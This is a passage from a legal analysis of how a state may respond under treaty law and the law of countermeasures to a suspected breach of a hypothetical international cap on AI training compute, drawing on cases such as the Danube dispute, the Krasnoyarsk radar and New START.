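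Suppose A skips all this and quietly turns B's inspectors away. When B complains, Article 65(5) still lets A give notice in reply and rely on the breach, unless A has already lost that right by acquiescence. But Article 65(5) does not provide that a late notice excuses A's earlier refusals, which A would probably have to justify as countermeasures.

### Does the three-month rule bind states outside the Convention?

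The United States is not a party to the Convention, so only those parts of the procedure that are also customary law bind it.

In the Danube case, Hungary had given Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending their treaty. Hungary and Slovakia agreed before the International Court of Justice that Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties at least generally reflect custom and contain procedural principles based on good faith. The court recorded this agreement but did not rule that custom requires three months' notice. It quoted its own 1980 opinion on moving a World Health Organization office out of Egypt, in which it had said that the proper length of notice varies with the case and that the parties should settle it by consulting in good faith. The court found Hungary's notice premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river, and did not hold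 that six days was too short in itself.

In 1998 the European Court of Justice went further and held that the specific procedural requirements of Article 65 are not part of customary law. The European Community had immediately suspended a trade agreement during the war in Yugoslavia in 1991, and a German wine importer called Racke challenged the resulting customs duties. The Community had relied on a fundamental change of circumstances rather than a breach, but Article 65 covers both grounds. In 2006 the International Court of Justice held, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, that Article 66 is not customary law either.

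The better view is therefore that custom requires A to give notice, state its reasons and allow B a reasonable time to answer, but not to wait three months or go through conciliation. This helps a state outside the Convention less than it seems to, because a court would judge afterwards whether the time was reasonable, and a government that had waited three months could defend its timing much more easily than one that had waited three weeks.

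### The demand to comply

Under Article 52 of the ILC Articles, A must call on B to stop the violation and make reparation before taking a countermeasure. A must also offer to negotiate and notify B that it has decided to take countermeasures. A can do all of this in one letter, because the Articles require no interval between the demand and the notice. A does not have to name the planned countermeasure in the letter.

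The duty to demand compliance is the better established of the two. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice listed such a demand among the conditions for a lawful countermeasure, and found that Czechoslovakia had met it by asking Hungary many times to resume work. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) traces the demand through a long line of state practice. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who led the Commission's work on state responsibility before Crawford, reported in 1992 that states had demanded compliance first in the overwhelming majority of cases, including urgent ones. States had sometimes frozen assets without a formal demand, but he explained that they did so during open disputes, when both sides had already exchanged accusations and a demand would have been unnecessary.

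The demand also has a practical purpose, since a state may not know it is breaking the law. B's government might learn about the company's training run only from A's letter. If it then stopped the run and deleted the model, A would have no reason to take countermeasures.

The injured state can make a demand with little effort. Dias notes that a demand needs no particular form or deadline, and that even a general public condemnation may be enough if it covers the wrongful act. An earlier draft of Article 52 suggests that in an urgent case, the injured state could act immediately after making its demand.

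The duty to give notice and offer negotiations is more controversial. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a strict version of it while the Commission was drafting the Articles. One objection was that a compulsory offer to negotiate would take away a state's free choice among peaceful means of settling disputes. Another was that a state that has ignored a demand may agree to talk only after countermeasures begin.

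The Commission answered part of this criticism with an exception in Article 52(2). A state may take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" without notice or an offer of talks. The Commission had in mind cases such as a freeze on B's funds in A's banks, which B could move within hours if A announced the freeze in advance. The rights that A may preserve therefore include its right to take an effective countermeasure. The exception does not cover the demand, which A must still make.

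Dias would widen the exception. She accepts prior notice as the general rule but thinks a state may skip it, even when the case is not urgent, if notice would defeat the measure's purpose and the two sides could still settle the dispute peacefully. The proposal is sensible, but it goes beyond the text of Article 52.

### Acting during negotiations or a court case

The United States acted against Air France in 1978 while it was still negotiating with France over Pan Am's flights. Their 1946 agreement required the two governments to consult regularly and let either start arbitration. The arbitrators therefore had to decide whether a state that has accepted such procedures may take countermeasures before exhausting them.

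The arbitrators in the United Nations' *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement* did not think that international law, as it stood, prohibited countermeasures during negotiations, though they were tempted to say that negotiating parties must not aggravate their dispute. They warned that each measure may provoke another, and that a state taking one should count on the other side's good sense and not on its weakness. The United States' offer of arbitration, which could settle the dispute sooner, helped its case.

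An agreement to arbitrate did not by itself change this result, because setting up a tribunal takes time. Until the tribunal can act, a state may take countermeasures but must do everything in its power to speed up the arbitration. Once the tribunal can act, it can normally order interim measures, which protect each side until judgment. A state then loses its right to start new countermeasures to the extent that interim measures can achieve the same aims. The arbitrators thought this rule might make governments more willing to accept arbitration, because they could still respond to a breach while they waited for the tribunal.

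Article 52(3) builds on this award. A must suspend its countermeasures if B's wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. If B is still training its model, A may continue its countermeasures even while the case is being heard. The tribunal must already exist, and a debate in the UN Security Council does not count. If B ignores the court's orders or refuses to take part, A may resume its countermeasures.

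B could try to exploit this rule by finishing the run and then offering to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Because the forbidden training would have ended, A would have to lift its countermeasures once the case began, and B could keep the model for the years the case might last. A could ask the court for an interim order, but it might not get one. But the example agreement has no clause on disputes, so the court would normally need A's consent to hear the case. A could refuse unless B sealed the model and admitted inspectors until judgment. France and the United States struck a similar bargain in 1978, when they agreed on a limited number of Pan Am flights during the arbitration.

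### Secret countermeasures in cyberspace

The strongest challenge to prior notice comes from governments that carry out cyber operations. In 2018 the United Kingdom said it did not always have to notify a hostile state before answering a covert cyber intrusion. It argued that international law could not require a state to expose highly sensitive capabilities in order to defend itself. In 2021 it also said it did not accept that a state must always call on the other side to comply before acting, according to the text in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database of national policies.

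Other governments have taken positions since. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, quotes many of these positions on a page also called *Countermeasures*. The table groups them, and relies on Dias for which governments would also waive the demand.

| Position on cyber countermeasures | Governments |
|---|---|
| A state may sometimes skip both the demand and the notice | United Kingdom (2021), United States (2021), Switzerland (2021), Italy (2021), Costa Rica (2023) |
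| A state may sometimes skip the notice, with no clear exception for the demand | France (2019), Netherlands (2019), Finland (2020), Israel (2020), Norway (2021), Sweden (2022), Denmark (2023) |
| A state must make the demand but may skip the notice in urgent cases | Austria (2024), Czech Republic (2024) |
| State practice still has to define the duty to notify | Canada (2022) |

These governments give different reasons for limiting the duty to give notice. Israel argues that advance notice may let the other side block a cyber operation, although it concedes that notice is more realistic in fields such as trade. Norway would skip notice if it might reveal sensitive methods or stop the measure from working. Costa Rica's exception is the broadest, covering every procedural requirement that would defeat the measure's purpose. Sweden stays closest to Article 52, requiring notice unless a state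 urgently needs to preserve its rights.

Brazil is sceptical for a different reason. In 2021 it questioned whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures were customary law, and warned that a victim might retaliate against the wrong state because attackers can disguise where an operation comes from. That risk supports prior notice, since a demand gives a wrongly accused government the chance to deny responsibility. More recently, CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reported on a national paper with the opposite conclusion, that attackers' anonymity often puts the injured state at a disadvantage and may make countermeasures necessary for its protection.

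China has not published a detailed position on notice. In 2001 it accepted countermeasures in principle but wanted restrictions to prevent abuse, and in 2017 it strongly opposed including them in a UN report on cyber security. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) compares the views of two Chinese and two European academics. Both pairs agreed that a state must always make the demand, and that in an urgent case it may skip advance notice as long as it still notifies the other side. The Chinese pair wanted this notice during the countermeasure or promptly afterwards, reasoning that a measure the other side never notices cannot persuade it to comply. Unlike the Europeans, they also thought that a state should always try to settle the dispute first, even in an urgent case, at least by offering to negotiate. The Chinese academics were not writing for their government,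 but a state planning to use this law against China should expect both arguments.

The Chinese experts are right about visibility. If A secretly slowed down B's cluster and B's engineers blamed faulty cables, B would feel no pressure to obey the treaty. The slowdown might still stop the violation directly, but Article 49 permits countermeasures only to induce the other state to comply.

These statements are also fairly weak evidence that custom has changed. Most come from developed countries, and they describe what governments think they may do more than what they have done. Secret countermeasures give other states hardly any practice to accept or reject. Dias concludes that the demand remains a condition for countermeasures in cyberspace as elsewhere, and that changing this would take more practice. The duty of advance notice is less firmly established, and many governments would support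 a state that skipped it for a good reason.

### The example agreement

Suppose B's company spreads its run of 3 x 10^27 operations evenly over 90 days, which would take about 965,000 of the chips described earlier. The company passes the cap of 10^27 at the end of day 30. Assume for now that A is right about the run. A discovers it on day 30, and B receives A's demand, notice of countermeasures and notice of suspension that evening.

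| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | The run passes the cap, and B receives A's letters. A may now take urgent countermeasures |
| 40 | A may take other countermeasures, if it has given B ten days to answer |
| 44 | A may suspend the treaty, if it has claimed special urgency, set a two-week deadline and received no objection |
| 90 | Training ends |
| About 121 | The three months' notice ends, and A may suspend the treaty if B has not objected |
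| 395 | If B objected on day 30, the 12 months for finding a solution end, and either state may request conciliation |
| About 880 | The conciliation commission reports, if everyone has used all the time the Convention allows |

The ordinary three-month notice period ends a month after the training does, and it could hardly fit inside a 90-day run even if A had discovered the run on the first day. A's countermeasures can begin after ten days' notice, with 50 days of training left. A chose the ten days itself, since no rule prescribes them. During that time the run grows from 1 x 10^27 operations to about 1.3 x 10^27, a modest increase to accept in return for being able to show that B had a chance to stop.

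Suspending the treaty would release A from its own obligations but would not stop the run, so the long wait matters less than the table suggests. During the three months, A would have to file about one declaration and accept about three inspections, if B spread its 12 visits evenly over the year. A can withhold both in the meantime as countermeasures, if this is proportionate. The Convention's waiting period does not rule this out, because Article 73 leaves questions of state responsibility open.

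None of the four responses that A's government is considering looks urgent. A can withhold a declaration just as effectively after ten days' notice, because B can do nothing in that time to prevent it. Even if B's inspectors are due on day 31, A can give written notice before turning them away. A model above the cap would take A months to train, so a short delay would make no difference. It would be odd to claim special urgency for ending the treaty while B's training run is under way, since ending it would free B from the cap.

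Other measures are more plausibly urgent. Suppose a trade agreement obliges A to deliver advanced chips to B on day 35, and B could add them to the cluster. A could not get the chips back after delivery, so it may have to hold the shipment at once to preserve its rights. Freezing the B government's money in A's banks is urgent for the reason the Commission gave.

A cyber operation that interrupted the run without amounting to force might also qualify. If A announced the operation with 60 days of training left, B would have time to disconnect the cluster from outside networks. The British and Norwegian positions would let A keep the operation secret, and Article 52(2) might too. A would still be wise to send the demand on day 30, because only a minority of the governments in the table would excuse it from doing so. By sending the demand, A would reveal that it knows about the run, which could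 lead the company to copy the weights or destroy records. But A would not have to reveal how it found out or what it will do next.

A's claim to urgency weakens the longer A waits. If A does nothing until day 60 and then acts without notice, B will ask why A could not have sent a letter during the previous month. After day 90 the training is over, and A would need a new reason for urgency, such as evidence that the company was about to publish the model's weights.

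## What if the breach is only suspected?

A estimates a 70% chance that a company in B has trained a model above the cap, which leaves a 30% chance that it has not. Under the law of countermeasures, whether A's response is lawful depends on what B actually did, not on what A believed. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, a state that relies on its own assessment of the facts "does so at its own risk".

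If A turns away B's inspectors and the suspected run never took place, A has broken the treaty. B, as the injured state, may demand that A readmit the inspectors and make reparation, and if A refuses, B may take countermeasures. A might see these as a second violation by B and respond again, although B had done nothing wrong throughout. Acting under Article 60 carries the same risk.

### Is an honest belief enough?

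The best authority for a looser standard is a passage in the 1978 award on the Air France flights. The arbitrators wrote that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States", and that a state may take countermeasures if, "in one State's view", a situation violates an obligation. Read alone, this suggests that the United States could have acted against Air France merely because it believed that France had broken their agreement.

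The Commission rejected that reading in a footnote to its commentary. It pointed out that the arbitrators went on to find France in breach, so they never decided that an unjustified belief would have been enough. Their statement is better read as describing who decides first. No court will rule before A acts, so A has to judge for itself, and a court may later find that A judged wrongly.

Mexico used the looser reading to defend its sweetener tax in the *Corn Products* case. It conceded that the arbitrators had no power to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, but argued that they did not need to. In Mexico's view, it only had to show that it genuinely believed it had a reasonable prospect of proving the breach before a tribunal that did have that power.

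The arbitrators disagreed in their 2008 decision, published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. They called an earlier violation an "absolute precondition" for countermeasures, and held that Mexico had to prove it like every other element of the defence. Mexico also asked them to pause the case until the two governments had settled the sugar dispute, but they declined, noting that it was still unresolved more than a year after the hearings. This reasoning directly answers the argument from honest belief, but it did not decide the case, because Mexico's defence had already failed on the ground that the investors had rights of their own.

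### The case for excusing a reasonable mistake

Cyber operations have revived the argument for a more lenient rule, because attackers hide their identity and can frame somebody else. *Scenario 21*, a legal exercise from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes a state that attacks another and plants clues pointing to a third. The victim then retaliates against the third state. An AI treaty could have the same problem. A country that wanted A and B to fall out could forge records of an oversized training run.

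The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international lawyers of the law on cyber operations, says that a state considering a response should act as a reasonable state would. According to CCDCOE, the factors that matter include how reliable, direct and specific the state's information is. But CCDCOE also reports that a majority of the lawyers considered countermeasures against the wrong state wrongful even if the state taking them had acted reasonably.

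Supporters of an excuse can argue that the accused state usually holds the best evidence. If A may act only when it is certain to be right, a careful government will often do nothing, and B gains by hiding its conduct. International law also takes account of mistakes in other areas. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, an error about an essential fact can invalidate a state's consent to a treaty, and a person accused of an international crime can sometimes plead a mistake of fact.

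Few lawyers have called a mistake a complete defence. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* cites a passage in one of Crawford's reports to the Commission, but notes that those who raise the idea often do not develop it. A more modest proposal is that good faith should reduce a state's responsibility without removing it. For this proposal, Dias refers to an early draft of the Commission's commentary and to work by Omer Elagab, Lori Damrosch and Mary Ellen O'Connell.

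There are good reasons to keep the strict rule. The Commission left mistake off its list of defences, and CCDCOE points out that none of the defences on the list requires an inquiry into fault or error. A full excuse would also make an innocent B bear the harm from A's error. And the excuse would be easy to abuse, because A would control most of the intelligence a court needed to judge whether the error was reasonable.

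The strict rule is therefore the law, but A might owe less reparation for its mistake if B helped to cause it. Under Article 39 of the ILC Articles, a court that sets reparation must consider whether the injured state contributed to its own injury, wilfully or through negligence. If B had blocked every attempt to check the suspected site, A could argue that it owed B less because B had contributed to A's wrong conclusion.

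### What would A have to prove?

The ILC Articles contain no rules on evidence, and international courts have no single standard of proof. Two Chinese and two European academics describe four standards in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025). None has an official percentage, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Would a well-founded 70% be enough? |
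|---|---|---|
| Prima facie evidence | Support the claim unless the other side rebuts it | Probably |
| Preponderance of evidence | Outweigh the evidence on the other side | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Make the claim highly probable | Doubtful |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no rational doubt | No |

The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof for graver accusations. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the court required evidence that was "fully conclusive". Breaking a training cap is a much less grave charge, but it is still a serious one to make against a government, so A should expect to need clear and convincing evidence.

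The court has rejected a claim that was probably better supported than A's. In 1988 a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Other mines moored in the area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility. The case concerned self-defence, but A would have the same difficulty proving B's responsibility if it had only a strong suspicion.

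When the accused state controls the evidence, a court can let the victim rely more freely on inference. In 1946 mines damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and Britain could not show directly who had laid them. The International Court of Justice said in 1949 that a victim in this position could use inferences if they left no room for reasonable doubt. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. The court did not reverse the burden of proof. Chen and colleagues likewise find no rule in current law requiring an accused state to prove its innocence in a cyber dispute.

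A percentage is not evidence, so a court would want to see the satellite images, purchase records or witnesses behind the estimate. If A's 70% rested mainly on an informant it could not name, A might be unable to prove anything. An estimate made with AI's help might raise further doubts. Chen and colleagues say that AI tools do not change the standard of proof, but that courts may have to examine whether anyone can explain and verify the results.

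Outside court, the Chinese and European academics disagree about how sure a state must be before it acts. The Europeans think international law sets no standard and the state bears the risk of error. The Chinese pair think the evidence must first reach some threshold, though they accept that nobody has defined it. Many lawyers favour a sliding scale, on which a more severe response needs stronger evidence. On that scale, A could withhold a declaration on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse every inspection. The scale helps A decide when to act, but it does not protect A if B turns out to be innocent.

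A does not have to publish its evidence. CCDCOE's *Note on the structure of articles* lists eleven governments that have taken this position on cyber operations, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. Russia has said that states should not publicly blame another state without supplying technical evidence. The Chinese academics warn that accusations without published evidence are more likely to be wrong. If A keeps its evidence secret, other governments also have less reason to believe A, and A may have to disclose the evidence anyway if the dispute reaches a court.

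A might also have obtained its evidence illegally, for instance by breaking into B's computers. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. The court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on what Britain found. The European academics would similarly let a state act on such evidence if its accusation is correct, but hold the state responsible for how it got the evidence. The Chinese pair would treat the response itself as unlawful, and A should expect B to make that argument.

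### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States spent six years in a similar position during the Cold War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It required each country to build new early-warning radars along the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help to guide defensive missiles. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

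In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Siberian radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the qualification. The Soviet government answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. Both sides agreed on the Siberian radar's location but disagreed about its purpose, which satellite photographs could not show. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let several members of Congress visit the unfinished buildings, but the visit did not end the dispute.

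American officials also disagreed about whether to call the radar a material breach. Those in favour argued that large radars take longer to build than the rest of a missile defence, so the limits on them were essential to the treaty. Opponents saw little military value in one unfinished radar and did not want to risk the whole treaty over it. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States warned that it might declare a material breach, but it never did. It continued to observe the treaty but refused to conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. That refusal was retorsion, because the United States had no duty to sign a new agreement.

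The Soviet Union halted construction in 1987 and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. That October its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty. Soviet planners had chosen the site largely because a permitted one further north would have cost more.

The American suspicion was correct, but the response would have been lawful even if the suspicion had been wrong. Waiting also carried fairly little risk, since the radar was years from working. An AI company can finish a training run in three months, so A could not expect to stop it by the same method. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also had a lot to do with the Soviet admission, and A cannot count on a similar change of leadership.

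### What could A learn about a hidden training run?

Outsiders can judge a data centre's size more easily than its use, as was the case with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The 90-day run described earlier needs about 965,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster draws about 1.35 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment that such a site requires. Since November 2025 the research group Epoch AI has published capacity estimates for large data centres, based partly on such images.

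Those images would not prove that anyone had exceeded the cap. The chips could be used to answer customers' questions, or to train four models with 0.75 x 10^27 operations each. Those four models would take the same 3 x 10^27 operations in total, and the treaty would allow all of them. A company could also spread the run over years on 100,000 chips, which would need about a tenth of the power, or divide the work among several sites. In a 2025 paper on distributed training, Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan warned that dividing the work among sites makes large runs harder to detect.

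To find out what the chips were doing, A would need access to the site or a source inside the company. The cable taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would produce good evidence, but only at sites where B had agreed to install them, and a company with something to hide would use another site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods. Some use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, while others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper adds that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

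A hypothetical example shows why it helps to have several detection methods. Suppose A uses six independent methods, each with a 50% chance of detecting a real violation and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. At least one method would detect a real violation about 98% of the time, but at least one would also raise a false alarm about 26% of the time when B was complying. If A waited for two alarms before accusing B, it would still catch about 89% of violations, and it would accuse a compliant B only about 3% of the time. The gain would be smaller with real methods, because the same deception might defeat several of them. Even so, a single alarm is a better reason to request an inspection than to retaliate.

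### When is a company's run a breach by its government?

Proving that the run took place would not by itself show that B had broken the treaty, because a private company's conduct is not normally attributable to its state. The International Law Commission cites the 1923 murder in Greece of an Italian general, Enrico Tellini, and members of his border commission. Jurists appointed by the League of Nations advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has failed to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice.

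The run would count as B's own act if a government laboratory carried it out, or if the company did so while exercising governmental powers that B's law had given it. It would also count if the company acted on B's instructions, such as an order from B's defence ministry for a model of that size, or under B's direction or control.

Funding alone would not make a state responsible for a group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that heavy American subsidies did not make the United States responsible for everything done by the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. State ownership is not enough either. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company's seizure of property was not attributed to the state, because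 nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

B could also become responsible afterwards by adopting the run as its own. According to Chen and colleagues, a government must do this clearly and explicitly, and approving of the conduct or benefiting from it is not enough. If B's army quietly started using the model, that would probably not count as adoption, but it would make B's claim of ignorance harder to believe.

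A has an easier case under the example agreement, because B promised not to "let" a company exceed the cap. A can therefore accuse B of failing to prevent the run. The Commission gives the example of an embassy seized by private individuals. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

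A and B could disagree about what "let" means. B could say that a government lets something happen only if it knows about it, while A would reply that a government also lets something happen if it never checks. A court might infer that B knew, as one did with Albania and the mines, though less easily if the company had secretly spread the work over 30 small sites.

### What can A do at 70%?

A has to be right both that the run took place and that B was responsible for it. Suppose A is 70% confident that the run took place and thinks there is an 80% chance that B let it happen if it did. A's confidence that B broke the cap is then 70% of 80%, or 56%. If A took countermeasures over the run alone, it would have a 44% chance of acting unlawfully, even if it chose a proportionate measure and gave proper notice.

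A can avoid much of this risk by asking to inspect the site. If B refuses, A can prove the refusal with its written request, B's reply and the testimony of the inspectors who were turned away. A does not have to show what the chips were doing or who ordered the run. It also does not matter if private guards closed the gate, because B itself has the duty to admit inspectors. The United States could likewise object to Russia's refusal of inspections under New START without proving that Russia was hiding anything. B might still have a defence, such as a fire at the site or A having already used its 12 inspections for the year. A should therefore make a precise request, offer a second date and keep a record of the answers.

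A refusal is also some evidence of the run. Suppose B would refuse 60% of the time if it had something to hide, and 20% of the time if it only wanted to protect trade secrets. A's estimate of the probability that the run took place should then rise from 70% to about 88%. That is still short of proof, so A should name the refusal as the breach it is answering and keep its response proportionate to the refusal. For example, it could close a comparable site to B's inspectors. If B persistently keeps inspectors out of the suspected building, that may be a material breach, and A could then begin the procedure for suspending the treaty without proving that the run took place.

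An undeclared cluster is also easier to prove than an oversized run. A can compare satellite images with B's quarterly declarations. If a large cluster is missing from the declarations, B has broken its duty to declare it, whatever the chips were used for. A would still have to show that the undeclared building held enough computing equipment to count as a large cluster.

While A is unsure, it can ask B for an explanation, reserve its rights and use retorsion. It can also build its own large cluster if it declares the cluster and keeps each model under the cap. The two governments could ask a neutral inspection body to examine the site. All these steps are lawful even if the run never happened.

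The hardest case for A is when B admits every inspector, the inspectors find nothing, and A's intelligence service still believes the company hid the run somewhere else. A then can't prove a breach, so any countermeasure is risky. The safest one is to withhold a single declaration. If A is wrong, it will have broken the treaty, but it would probably owe B little more than the missing declaration and an apology.

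## How have states used these rules in practice?

Russia and the United States relied on different grounds in their dispute over New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, alleging material breach and a change of circumstances. The United States called the suspension invalid and responded with countermeasures. No court heard the dispute, so neither government had to prove its case.

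New START had much the same structure as the example agreement, with a cap on weapons and declarations and inspections to check it. From 2018 each country could have at most 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. They exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to discuss problems. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports 328 inspections and 25,449 notifications by February 2023.

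### Russia stops inspections and suspends New START

The two governments paused inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States ended the pause in June 2022, and in August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia then used a clause that allows temporary exemptions to exempt all its facilities from inspection. It argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that the clause covered specific conditions at specific sites, and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission four days before it was due to begin.

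In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had broken its obligations to admit inspectors and to hold the postponed meeting within 45 days. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the finding on 8 February, and on 21 February President Putin announced the suspension. Russia sent formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending notifications the same day. It promised to keep to the limits on weapons.

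Russia's most specific claim of material breach concerned 56 launch tubes on American submarines and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States no longer counted them because, it said, it had converted them so that they could not carry nuclear weapons. Russia said it could not confirm the conversions (Bugos 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). If true, the claim was serious. On 1 March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed, so another 97 would have put it about 12% over the limit.

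But Russia had made this complaint for years and still agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for another five years. It may therefore have acquiesced in the breach and lost the right to invoke it. Russia could answer that it had never stopped objecting. However, the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) points out that the two sides had agreed on extra voluntary measures to deal with the submarine launchers. Russia's response also fitted the complaint badly. It gave up the inspections that would have let it examine the converted launchers, but kept observing the limits that it accused the United States of exceeding.

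Russia also argued that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it in Ukraine, contrary to principles in the treaty's preamble. This is a weak claim of material breach, because a preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty's obligations but does not normally create any. Under the Danube judgment, violating rules outside the treaty is not a material breach of it either.

Russia's second ground was a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty if an unforeseen change removes an essential basis of its consent and radically transforms what the treaty still requires it to do. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who had negotiated New START for the United States, replied that American aid to Ukraine did neither. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024) recounts their argument, which is persuasive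 because Russia had to declare and limit the same weapons as before. Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change that it caused by violating an obligation to another party. Russia had invaded Ukraine in breach of the UN Charter, and the American policy it complained about was a response to that invasion.

Russia had a better argument for delaying inspections. According to Bugos, it complained that Washington wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine was trying to strike with American help. That might have justified temporarily closing a particular base, but it could hardly explain why Russia stopped sending data.

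The suspension was also procedurally defective. The Vienna Convention's three-month notice period did not apply between Russia and the United States, because the United States is not a party, but customary law still requires giving the other state a reasonable time to respond. The suspension took effect a week after Putin's speech, and the formal notice gave the United States no time to respond.

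Russia could instead have withdrawn. Johnson (2025), in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, notes that New START had no clause on suspension but let either party leave if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal took three months and would have freed the United States from the limits. By suspending, Russia kept something to bargain with. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin said Russia would not resume implementation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia could not have defended its suspension as a countermeasure, because New START did not oblige the United States to do either.

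### The four American countermeasures

The United States could probably have treated Russia's refusal of inspections as a material breach and suspended New START. But suspending the whole treaty would have released Russia from the limit of 1,550 warheads. In a diplomatic note on 14 March 2023, the United States told Russia that the Russian suspension of the treaty was invalid and that Russia remained bound. The United States then stopped performing some of its obligations but continued to observe the treaty's central limits.

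The United States clearly met the procedural conditions. In February a State Department spokesperson publicly described what Russia needed to do to comply, and in March the United States proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, which Russia rejected. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) records that the United States notified Russia of the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied.

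**Data exchange.** The United States and Russia owed each other a data update on 30 March. The United States withheld its update after confirming that Russia would not send one. This was proportionate on almost any test, because each country withheld the same kind of information. It was easy to reverse, since the United States could send the data later. In May it published its totals for deployed warheads and launchers, a small part of what it had withheld.

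**Notifications.** From 1 June the United States stopped telling Russia when missiles and launchers moved or changed status. Russia had stopped sending such notices three months earlier, so this was proportionate too. It was less reversible, because learning months later that a missile had moved is of little use. The International Law Commission's commentary allows for that kind of loss, and a complete new database would have replaced much of the missing information. The United States continued to announce missile launches and major exercises, which it owed Russia under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. These notices help prevent a test or exercise from being mistaken for an attack, so withholding them would have been much more dangerous.

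**Inspections.** Also from 1 June, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew and the standing clearances for their aircraft. Russia had kept American inspectors out since the previous August, so the response was again equivalent. Washington could reissue visas quickly, but neither side could make up a missed inspection. Russia probably lost little, because it had not announced an inspection since February 2020.

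The United States also refused to send telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. This may have been retorsion rather than a countermeasure, in which case the conditions for countermeasures did not apply. New START required the two sides to exchange telemetry only for a number of launches they agreed on each year, and Russia would not meet to agree on a number. The State Department itself pointed out that the treaty did not oblige the United States to send telemetry unilaterally.

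The easiest objection to the American measures, that they were not meant to induce compliance, would probably have failed in court. Article 49 permits countermeasures only for that purpose. *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (Bugos, 2023) quotes Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, as saying that the measures would keep Russia from receiving "benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by", which sounds more like restoring a balance. But Sullivan added that they would show Russia the benefits of complying again, and other officials consistently gave compliance as the aim.

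The measures matched what Russia had already given up, so they took away information and access that Russia had shown little interest in keeping. The United States therefore had little reason to expect them to work, though it had a strong case that they were lawful.

### What happened to New START?

Russia never returned to compliance. A State Department official said on 2 June 2023 that Russia had refused to change course in talks the week before. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* confirms that Russia stayed out of parts of the verification system until 2026. At 18 a year, the United States lost about 60 inspections between August 2022 and the treaty's expiry, as well as six data updates.

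The limits on weapons held up better. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits in 2024, but thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The department called this a "serious compliance concern" but did not claim that the possible excess was a material breach, and it found no threat to American national security.

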